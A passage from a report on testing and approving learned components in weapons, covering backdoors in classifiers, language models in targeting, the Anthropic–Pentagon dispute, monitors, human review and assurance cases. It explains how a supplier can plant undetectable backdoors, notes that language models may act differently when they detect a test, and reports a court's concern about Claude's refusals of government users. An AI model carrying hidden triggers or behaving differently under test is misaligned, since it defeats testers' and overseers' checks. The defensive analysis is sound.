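Here *k* is 1 if the square is present and 0 otherwise. A tank with fresh tracks scores 0.97 without the square and about 0.002 with it. On vehicles without a square, this detector behaves exactly like detector B, so a clean trial on ten million of them would give no evidence about how it responds to the square. If the attacker made the last term +10*k*, a delivery van with a square on its roof would score 0.998. He could then make the munition strike a civilian vehicle of his choice.

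Testers can't try every sign that might trigger a backdoor. An eight-by-eight square of black or white cells has 2^64 possible patterns, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Cleverer searches can be much faster, and engineers can look for suspicious groups among the training pictures or in the network's internal values. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) think these methods would probably expose an attacker who relied on poisoned data, but they show that a supplier who trains the network can hide a backdoor much better.

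"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. The first applies to any classifier. A malicious supplier can add a backdoor so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original give different answers. With the key, the supplier can change the answer for any input by altering that input slightly. This result assumes that the buyer can run the classifier but not inspect it, and that secure digital signatures exist.

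In the second result, the buyer has all the weights and the training data but still can't distinguish an altered network from an unaltered one with any efficient algorithm. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the network. The supplier can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers particular training methods for fairly simple networks, including one with a single hidden layer, but not modern detectors with many layers. It also relies on the assumption, common in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution.

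The theorems are further limited for the munition because they concern small changes to the numbers a classifier receives, and an attacker can hardly control those numbers precisely by painting a vehicle. Targeting decision-support software is more exposed, because someone with access to the video files could alter them directly. The theorems also don't show how likely any supplier is to plant a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a planted trigger, which seems right as long as the buyer has no other reason to trust the supplier.

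The result also limits mathematical proof. If a network contains a trigger that works through small changes to an input, a sound verifier can never prove that changes of that size leave the label unchanged. If the verifier usually completed such proofs quickly for honest networks, its failure on an altered network would reveal the alteration, which the theorem rules out. For the networks that the second result covers, an efficient verifier must therefore fail about as often on honest networks as on altered ones.

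### Defences against a planted trigger

The buyer can try to keep the trigger out of the network instead of looking for it afterwards. She can record who collected and labelled each picture, limit who may change the training data, and have the network trained on government computers. Technicians can use a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights to check that the munition carries the same file, though a trigger that was already in the file would remain.

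Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stricter control, in which the supplier proves that it ran the agreed training program correctly. The buyer would have to provide the random numbers, or the supplier would have to prove that it drew them honestly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training alone. This approach also works only where the supplier provides just the computing power for an agreed training method. A defence contractor normally provides expertise as well, such as designing the network and choosing the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

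Briefly retraining the delivered network may not disturb the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that triggers of their first kind can survive such retraining, and it is not known whether those of the second kind can. The retrained detector would need a new trial in any case.

Filtering the input can help if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a filter that, like randomised smoothing, adds random noise to each input. A supplier who knows what noise the buyer will use can design a trigger that survives it. The buyer could add more noise, but enough to remove a strong trigger might also make the detector useless on ordinary pictures. Controlling who trains the network, and with what, seems the most dependable of these defences for the munition, because nobody has to guess what the trigger looks like.

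### Language models in targeting software

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, and choosing one. Targeting decision-support software can use such a model to summarise intelligence reports or draft the case for a strike. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the US military's uses of Claude, a language model made by Amodei's company, Anthropic.

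The munition's detector either marks a vehicle or does not, so testers can count its errors. A language model's summary is harder to score. Suppose 20 reports describe a compound, and one mentions that a family has just moved in. A summary that leaves out the family could be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. Testers have to decide in advance which facts a summary must contain, and people have to read the results. Developers can make testing easier by restricting the model to a fixed list of answers and requiring it to cite a report for each, but they lose some of the flexibility they chose a language model for.

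A model's answer can also depend on how the analyst phrases the question. "Is this truck military?" and "Could this truck be civilian?" may produce contradictory answers about the same truck. Suppose testers ask a model about 200 cases, using five wordings for each, and 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of 4%. If those 40 errors fall on 30 different cases, then 15% of the cases have at least one wording that produces an error. The operating envelope for such software should therefore list the permitted questions, or the software should write the questions itself.

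Even identical questions can produce different answers, because the program often picks each word at random, weighted by its estimated probability. Developers can make it always take the most likely word, but rounding differences on the server can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely, and the rest of the text may then differ. If the model wrongly recommends a strike in 5% of runs on one case, a single run will probably look fine. Testers would need 59 independent runs of that case to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. An analyst who wanted the wrong recommendation and kept asking would have a 64% chance of getting it within 20 tries, so the software should record every run.

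Many organisations use language models that run on the supplier's computers. The supplier can change the weights, the standing instructions or the safety filters without changing the product's name. Earlier test results would then no longer apply to the system in use, and the user might not know. Rerunning 50 stored questions every morning could catch a drastic change, but not a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, which would mean about two errors per run instead of one. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes is more useful, especially if the armed forces hold their own copy of the model.

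Errors become harder to notice when software passes text through several steps. One model might translate an intercepted message, a second summarise it, a third match it against a list of suspects and a fourth draft a recommendation. If the translation turns "may have met the commander" into "met the commander", every later step will treat the meeting as a fact. With five steps that are each right 98% of the time, about 10% of recommendations will contain at least one error, if the errors are independent and no later step corrects them. Testers who give each step only correct input will not see how it handles an earlier mistake, so they also need to test the whole chain. Language models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result in an obviously artificial trial is less reassuring.

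### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and one of its customers, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), were in dispute over whether models like Claude are fit for autonomous weapons and who should decide. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Department asked in January for unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

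On 26 February, Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not rule them out permanently. He added that the Department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

Amodei is in a good position to know his company's models, and he risked losing a large customer by making the statement. But it contains no error rate, test or standard, so outsiders can't check the claim. It also doesn't apply to every learned component. A narrow tank detector may be reliable enough for a task even if a general language model is not, but its own trials have to show that.

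The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. The Department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses to allow, and did not claim that Claude was reliable enough. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Department, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier who keeps such control over critical software creates operational uncertainty.

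President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, notes that the US military kept using Claude in its war on Iran in the meantime.

Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws and got opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August, that court held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit the definition. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim".

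On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the court held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that Claude had already refused some government users' requests. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not safety restrictions that a US company adds openly.

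Anthropic worried about mistakes that nobody would stop, and the Department worried about refusals. Testers could measure how often a model refuses much as they measure how often it misses tanks, by giving it realistic tasks and counting. That would not fully address the Department's concern, because the supplier could train a later version to refuse more. Keeping a fixed copy would address it better, although the copy would still have the refusals already trained into it. Henderson's distinction also matters to buyers, who can test for a restriction that the supplier has disclosed but may have no way to find a hidden trigger.

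OpenAI, another supplier to the Department, claims similar limits. Varella reports that it reached an agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's designation. The reported wording barred independent control of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so the Department could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a broader statement, published by OpenAI in July, that its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

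Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from adding safeguards at all (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

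## Limits, monitors and human checks around the component

Engineers can restrict what the munition does with its detector's output even if nobody can establish everything the detector will do. A hidden trigger could make the detector mark a delivery van as a target, but it could not make the munition fly 200 kilometres on a battery that lasts 40 kilometres. An official can approve a whole system instead of certifying the network, if the system has simple limits around the network, a mechanism that takes over when something goes wrong, or a person who confirms each target. The network then has to be good enough only for the risks that these safeguards leave.

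### Limits on area, time, strikes and targets

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack. It also called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism for it to destroy or neutralise itself. States were to ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

Limits on area are the easiest to verify. Suppose the munition may attack only inside a box five kilometres by four. A few lines of ordinary code compare its position with the edges, and engineers can test that code or prove it correct by conventional methods. They also have to allow a margin for navigation error and turning. If the position may be wrong by 50 metres, and the munition flies at 30 metres a second, takes two seconds to react and needs 100 metres to turn, it must start turning 210 metres before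 the edge. The commander can then expect the munition not to hit a village a kilometre outside the box, even if the detector would mark cars there as targets. Jamming or false satellite signals could still defeat the limit by giving the munition the wrong position, so it needs a second way to navigate. The limit also doesn't prevent the munition from striking the wrong vehicle inside the box.

A time limit reduces the number of vehicles the munition encounters. If 100 civilian vehicles an hour use the road, the munition encounters 50 in a half-hour flight, as in the earlier example, and has a 64% chance of wrongly marking at least one. In a 12-minute flight it encounters about 20, which lowers the chance to about 33%. The commander's information also has less time to go out of date, although a bus may still arrive in the first minute.

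The single warhead limits each munition to one wrong strike, but it does not limit the total number of wrong strikes in an operation. If a force launched 40 munitions over heavy traffic where one vehicle in 50 was military, and each struck the first vehicle it marked, about 20 would hit civilian vehicles. The limit on engagements therefore has to cover all the munitions the force launches.

Limits on target type are weaker because the detector usually enforces them. An order to attack only armoured vehicles does not protect a van that the detector has marked as armoured. Engineers could add a rule based on a separate measurement. For example, the software could use a laser rangefinder to help estimate a vehicle's length and ignore anything shorter than five metres. That would exclude most family cars, but not buses or combine harvesters.

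### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a condition many times a second while the component runs. If the condition fails, the monitor disconnects the component and hands control to a simpler, verified function. Engineers often call this a simplex architecture. For example, a learned controller might fly an aircraft until the monitor calculates that the aircraft is about to leave its safe range of speeds and angles. A conventional autopilot would then take over.

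The monitor has to act while the simpler function can still succeed. For the munition, that function could cancel the attack, disarm the warhead and fly to an empty disposal area. A munition can usually call off its attack safely, whereas a self-driving car in fast traffic may have no harmless option. But in the last second of a dive it may be too late to turn away, so engineers need to work out the latest point at which an abort works. The monitor offers no protection after that. Holding fire is itself dangerous for some weapons, such as an air-defence battery, which may let a missile through to a town if it stops firing.

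A monitor can check position, time and speed using instruments that do not depend on the network, but checking that a marked vehicle is a tank is harder. So a monitor can give firm guarantees about where and when the munition attacks, but only indirect evidence about whether it has picked the right vehicle.

A monitor can check indirectly for a rise in false positives by counting how many vehicles the detector marks as targets. Suppose the munition first observes fifty vehicles with its attack function switched off, and the monitor cancels the mission if the detector marks five or more. If all fifty were civilian and the errors were independent, the monitor would cancel about 0.3% of missions at the usual false-positive rate of 2%, and about 98% in snow, where the rate was 20%. But a column of ten tanks would also trigger a cancellation, so the monitor would cancel the missions for which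 the commander most wants the munition. An out-of-distribution alarm avoids that problem, but it detects unusual images rather than mistakes.

If a monitor's false alarms cancel one mission in five, its users will look for a way to switch it off. The requirement should therefore limit the monitor's false alarms as well as the detector's, and name the person who may override the monitor.

### What a human check adds

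A person can use information that a simple monitor cannot. Suppose the munition's detector again encounters 1,000 vehicles, 20 military and 980 civilian, and a reviewer decides whether to approve each mark it makes.

| Human check | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| Keeps 95% of true marks, rejects 90% of false ones | about 18 | about 2 | 90% |
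| Keeps 95% of true marks, rejects 30% of false ones | about 18 | about 14 | 57% |

The reviewer who rejects 90% of the false marks might have a second camera angle or a report from someone near the road. The one who rejects only 30% might be looking at the same blurred image that misled the detector. Testers should measure reviewers on the detector's own false marks rather than on ordinary civilian vehicles. The second reviewer might recognise 99% of ordinary civilian vehicles, but the ones the detector sends her are the few that look like tanks.

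A reviewer has to be able to tell good marks from bad ones, and general suspicion of the marks is not enough. If she rejected half of them at random, she would halve the numbers of both civilian vehicles and tanks struck, so precision would stay at 49%.

What the munition does when it receives no instruction from a person also matters. If it attacks unless a person stops it, an enemy who jams the radio link removes the human check. If it attacks only after a person approves, jamming prevents the attack. The second rule is safer for civilians, but its vulnerability to jamming gives armed forces a reason to prefer the first.

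### Experiments on machine advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People with this bias may follow the system even when other information contradicts it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

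Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. This comparison group came from the 9,000 adults in nine countries surveyed by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave advice, and the participant could change their answer.

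When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues also give unadjusted figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. These are lower because they are shares of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

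Kahn and colleagues found that about 45% of trials in both groups showed algorithm aversion. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if all of those trials involved rejecting correct advice, people rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

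The cadets also switched more often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when they were told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The experimenters had randomised whether the advice was right, so these descriptions had no bearing on its accuracy. A test report can therefore change how much reviewers rely on a detector, which is useful if the report is sound but harmful otherwise.

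The cadets' 8.3% leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and would also approve the false mark, so it does not measure the share of false marks that soldiers would approve. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst normally sees the detector's box from the start. Asking analysts for their own judgement first might be a simple safeguard. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

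Experienced personnel may distrust the software instead. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed strong algorithm aversion across two experiments, especially where an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion. The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the software recommends, although people may be more careful in a study than at the end of a long shift. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggested that users sometimes give such software's output no weight.

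A human check depends on the reviewer's effort as well as their trust in the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave too little weight to AI predictions, but made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their setting was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. That policy would be risky for the munition, because a detector can give its highest scores to unfamiliar objects.

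A better detector may also weaken the human check. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Where half the vehicles are military, 98% of the detector's marks are right, so a reviewer who approves everything will rarely see a mistake. Supervisors could insert false marks to keep the reviewer attentive and measure how many she catches.

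### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries, which had no learned components, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that three aircrew died. The system had misidentified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

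The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would have little time to think. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board also blamed the equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft, which had performed poorly in earlier exercises, and weak communications that could leave a battery isolated.

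The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%, though many of those flights may never have come near a battery. Real targets were so rare that a very low error rate still made a substantial share of engagements wrong, as with the detector over a busy road.

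The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would help even if operators kept trusting the software too much. More human control does not always help. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

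### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, the software that marks suspected militants in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had selected each person (Longreads, 2024). One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that he was male, although they knew the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases (Longreads, 2024).

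The Israeli military said that the software's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Kahn and colleagues also consider the claim about seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the Washington Post. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The original allegations came from anonymous officers, and outsiders have no trial data to check either account.

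The 10% error figure is a share of the people marked, so if it is right, the precision is 90%. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, gives a figure of 37,000 potential targets, and 10% of those would be 3,700 people. The alleged check could do little for most of them, because it would catch a woman whom the software had marked in place of a man, but not a male civilian. More time would not help unless the officer also looked at evidence about whether the man was a fighter. The dispute over the 20 seconds therefore leaves out the important question of what information the reviewers had.

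### The school in Minab

The US strike on a school in Minab in February 2026 raises the same question. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials. The main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. Officials said some staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated intelligence.

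Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that the reporting does not show an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report that seems to conflict with the claim that staff wrongly expected the software to warn them. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". If they are right, the monitor worked and people overrode it. The two accounts could both be true if different people used different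 parts of the system.

Human reviewers who relied on the same database had little chance of finding the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued in March that they had little reason to doubt that the site was military without comparing current satellite photographs with older ones. They were in a similar position to the munition's reviewer who sees only the misleading image. A recent photograph would have given them independent evidence. A specialist in preventing civilian harm might have done so too, but NDTV reports that US Central Command had cut its team of such specialists from ten to one, and that none reviewed the site.

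The pace of strikes in the Iran war left less room for such checks. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. An error rate of only 1% would mean 130 mistaken strikes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the scale and speed of attacks as an effect of targeting software separate from its influence on human judgement.

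### Whether human control can make up for unpredictability

The campaign Stop Killer Robots, in *Box IV* (2026), treats an adequate understanding of a system's effects as a key part of human control, and says that this understanding depends partly on predictability. It also doubts that realistic simulations can reliably test complex systems. Armed forces, by contrast, often defend their targeting software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. On this view, predictability matters less because the person will stop the component's mistakes.

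The first view has some merit for decision-support software. An analyst with time and a second source of information can reject a wrong mark that nobody foresaw. The reviewer who raised precision from 49% to 90% did not need to know in advance which vehicles the detector would get wrong, but whoever organised her work needed to know roughly how many marks to expect.

If snow raises the false-positive rate to 20%, for example, the detector marks 196 of the 980 civilian vehicles as well as 19 military ones. Even if the good reviewer still rejects 90% of the false marks, about 20 civilian vehicles stay marked, along with 18 military ones. Precision is then 48%, slightly worse than on an ordinary day with no reviewer. She also has 215 marks to check instead of 39. If she had two minutes for each before, she now has about 22 seconds, so she will probably reject fewer than 90% of the false marks.

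Human review can therefore correct individual errors that nobody predicted, but it works much less well when nobody predicted the error rate. The munition's autonomous mode has no reviewer. The commander exercises control by choosing the box, the time and the road, and she can choose them well only if she knows roughly what the detector will do there.

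## Judging the evidence and approving the weapon

The official who decides on the munition will have trial reports, perhaps a few proofs, and a description of the limits around the detector. Each supports part of the case for approval, and the official needs to see how they fit together and what they leave out. Engineers show this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have written similar cases for decades.

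### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "in summer daylight over open country, the detector marks at most 2.5% of civilian vehicles". The evidence for it is a trial in which the detector wrongly marked 60 of 3,000 civilian vehicles. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the reasoning is that the 3,000 results were independent, the vehicles resembled those the munition will meet, and people labelled them correctly. Writers often leave the argument out because it seems obvious, which makes mistakes in it easy to miss.

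A good case also states the doubts a critic might raise. She might dispute the claim itself with a video in which the detector marks ten vans out of 100. She might distrust the evidence because annotators mislabelled some vehicles. Or she might accept the trial result but reject the argument because all 3,000 vehicles drove past the same hill.

Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until they reach claims they can support directly. The resulting argument can look stronger than it is. Suppose the main claim depends on ten smaller claims, and the official is 95% confident in each. If her doubts are independent, she should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true (0.95^10). If they are not independent, that figure could be as low as 50%.

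### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a six-stage method for building such a case for a learned component in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Engineers carry out the stages while they develop the component.

1. Scoping: the team works out how the component could contribute to harm. For the munition, a wrong mark on a van in autonomous mode could lead to a strike.
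2. Requirements: it turns that danger into measurable limits, such as the 2% false-positive rate.
3. Data: it argues that the pictures cover the operating envelope and that the test pictures are separate from the training pictures.
4. Learning: it justifies the choice of network and training method.
5. Verification: it tests the finished model against the requirements, using pictures the developers have not seen.
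6. Deployment: it shows that the model still meets the requirements inside the munition, with the real camera and chip.

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is meant for offline supervised learning, which is how the munition's developer trained the detector. It suits a language model that drafts the case for a strike less well. The requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. For the munition, these are the two error rates and how stable they are when the light or the camera angle varies. Neither requirement covers the choice of target class, so lawyers need to take part from the scoping stage.

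*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a learned pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake. The process produces 34 items of safety evidence for this one component. The braking system, SMIRK, runs in a simulator, so its safety case supports using it there but not on a public road.

### A short case for the munition

The main claim for the munition might be that a commander can foresee its effects well enough to make the judgements the law requires, if she launches it in autonomous mode, in summer daylight, into a five-by-four-kilometre area of open country. Suppose that, besides the trial on civilian vehicles, testers showed the detector 1,000 armoured vehicles and it marked 950. The 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is then a little over 93%.

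| Smaller claim | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector marks at most 2.5% of civilian vehicles | Trial: 60 of 3,000 | Local vehicles may look different |
| It marks at least 93% of armoured vehicles | Trial: 950 of 1,000 | The enemy may repaint them |
| The munition attacks only inside the box | Proof of the boundary code, plus flight trials | Jamming may give it a false position |
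| The chip gives the same marks as the tested model | Trial: the same images on both | Rounding may change a few scores |
| The box contains few civilian vehicles | Limit on use: reconnaissance before launch | Traffic may arrive during the flight |
| The detector still works when the enemy tries to deceive it | Weak: one team's attempts to fool it | No failure rate follows from them |
| The network has no hidden trigger | Weak: control over data and training | No trial can rule one out |
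| The munition spares armoured ambulances | None | The trial included none |
| The munition spares crews who surrender | None | The detector cannot recognise surrender |

The case changes what the official should tell commanders. If the munition wrongly marked exactly 2% of civilian vehicles and missed exactly 5% of military ones, at least 16% of the vehicles in the area had to be military to keep precision at 90%. With the limits from the trials (2.5% wrong marks and 93% detection), the minimum is about 20%. That condition alone is too loose, because an area with ten armoured vehicles and 40 civilian ones would meet it, yet the commander should expect up to one wrong mark. If the official also allows no more than four civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong marks falls to 0.1 at most. With ten armoured vehicles and four civilian ones, the first vehicle that the munition marks would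 be civilian about 1% of the time, assuming that it meets the vehicles in random order.

The row on ambulances is more serious than it looks. Armoured ambulances travel with armoured columns, so a stretch of desert with no civilian traffic may still contain the vehicle that the detector is most likely to confuse with a target. The official could limit attacks to columns in which someone has recently identified every vehicle and found no ambulance. Crews are more likely to surrender once an attack has begun, so the official could also reduce the risk to those who do by forbidding a second launch into the same box until a person has looked at it.

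### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In her view, engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe look for reasons to say so. The munition's supplier would also lose a sale if the case failed.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her view. In September 2006 a fire brought it down over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the engineers who prepared the Nimrod's safety case a few years earlier had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The review also criticised an independent adviser for endorsing the case without checking it properly.

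Defenders of assurance cases reply that people would have the same bias without them, and that critics can at least challenge a written argument, while test reports alone can leave the same false assumption unstated. They also recommend listing doubts beside each claim, so that engineers have to look for reasons they might be wrong.

These replies are only partly convincing. Anyone could have challenged the Nimrod case, but the people who should have done so didn't, and a supplier can fill a list of doubts with ones that are easy to answer. The better remedy is to pay a second team to argue that the munition is unacceptable, and to let that team choose some of the tests. The developer should also write down before the trial what result would make it withdraw a claim, such as more than 75 wrong marks among 3,000 vehicles. It is hard to tell from accident records whether assurance cases make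 systems safer overall, because accidents are rare and the projects that use such cases differ from other projects in many other ways.

### Who approves in the United States

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 (DoD 2023). The directive calls for testing that gives confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This is close to requiring predictability, since the weapon has to do what people foresaw, but the directive sets no error rate. The phrase about adaptive adversaries is demanding because it corresponds to one of the weakly supported rows in the munition's case.

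An autonomous weapon that uses lethal force generally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review if the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

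Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that this boundary is unclear. The directive's example of such a group is "a particular formation of enemy tanks." If the tanks have scattered by the time a drone swarm arrives, 20 minutes after reconnaissance found them, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. The munition could therefore avoid the senior review if its operator sends it after a named column, even though it would use the same detector and might find a bus where the column used to be. Whether a weapon needs a full assurance case should depend on what its detector decides, regardless of the weapon's label.

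The directive may have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. Anyone preparing a case for approval should confirm which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

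The memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not mention predictability. It defines reliability as performing as required, "without failure", under given conditions. Read literally, this would exclude a detector with any false positives, so the requirement needs a limit on how many errors are acceptable. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". A supplier can show this only for conditions that someone has named and tested, such as light snow, because the range of unintended conditions is unlimited. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

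NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that Directive 3000.09 contains no specific testing protocols for AI. Those protocols are in lower-level documents, mainly the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing, which draws part of its authority from the directive. Testers can use a manual to plan a trial of the weapon, but the senior officials still have to decide how good the result must be.

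The Department's AI strategy of January 2026 pushes towards wider use. It calls for suppliers to let the armed forces put their models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such a clause sets out what the contract allows, but the reviewer should not treat it as evidence that the munition's detector is good enough for a particular use to be lawful.

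The case for approving decision-support software may depend on a person checking each target. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays a Bloomberg report on US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If a reviewer approves software because an analyst will confirm every target it marks, she should make that a written condition of approval. Otherwise, a later change in doctrine could remove the main reason for the approval without anyone noticing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself.

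### The cuts to the operational test office

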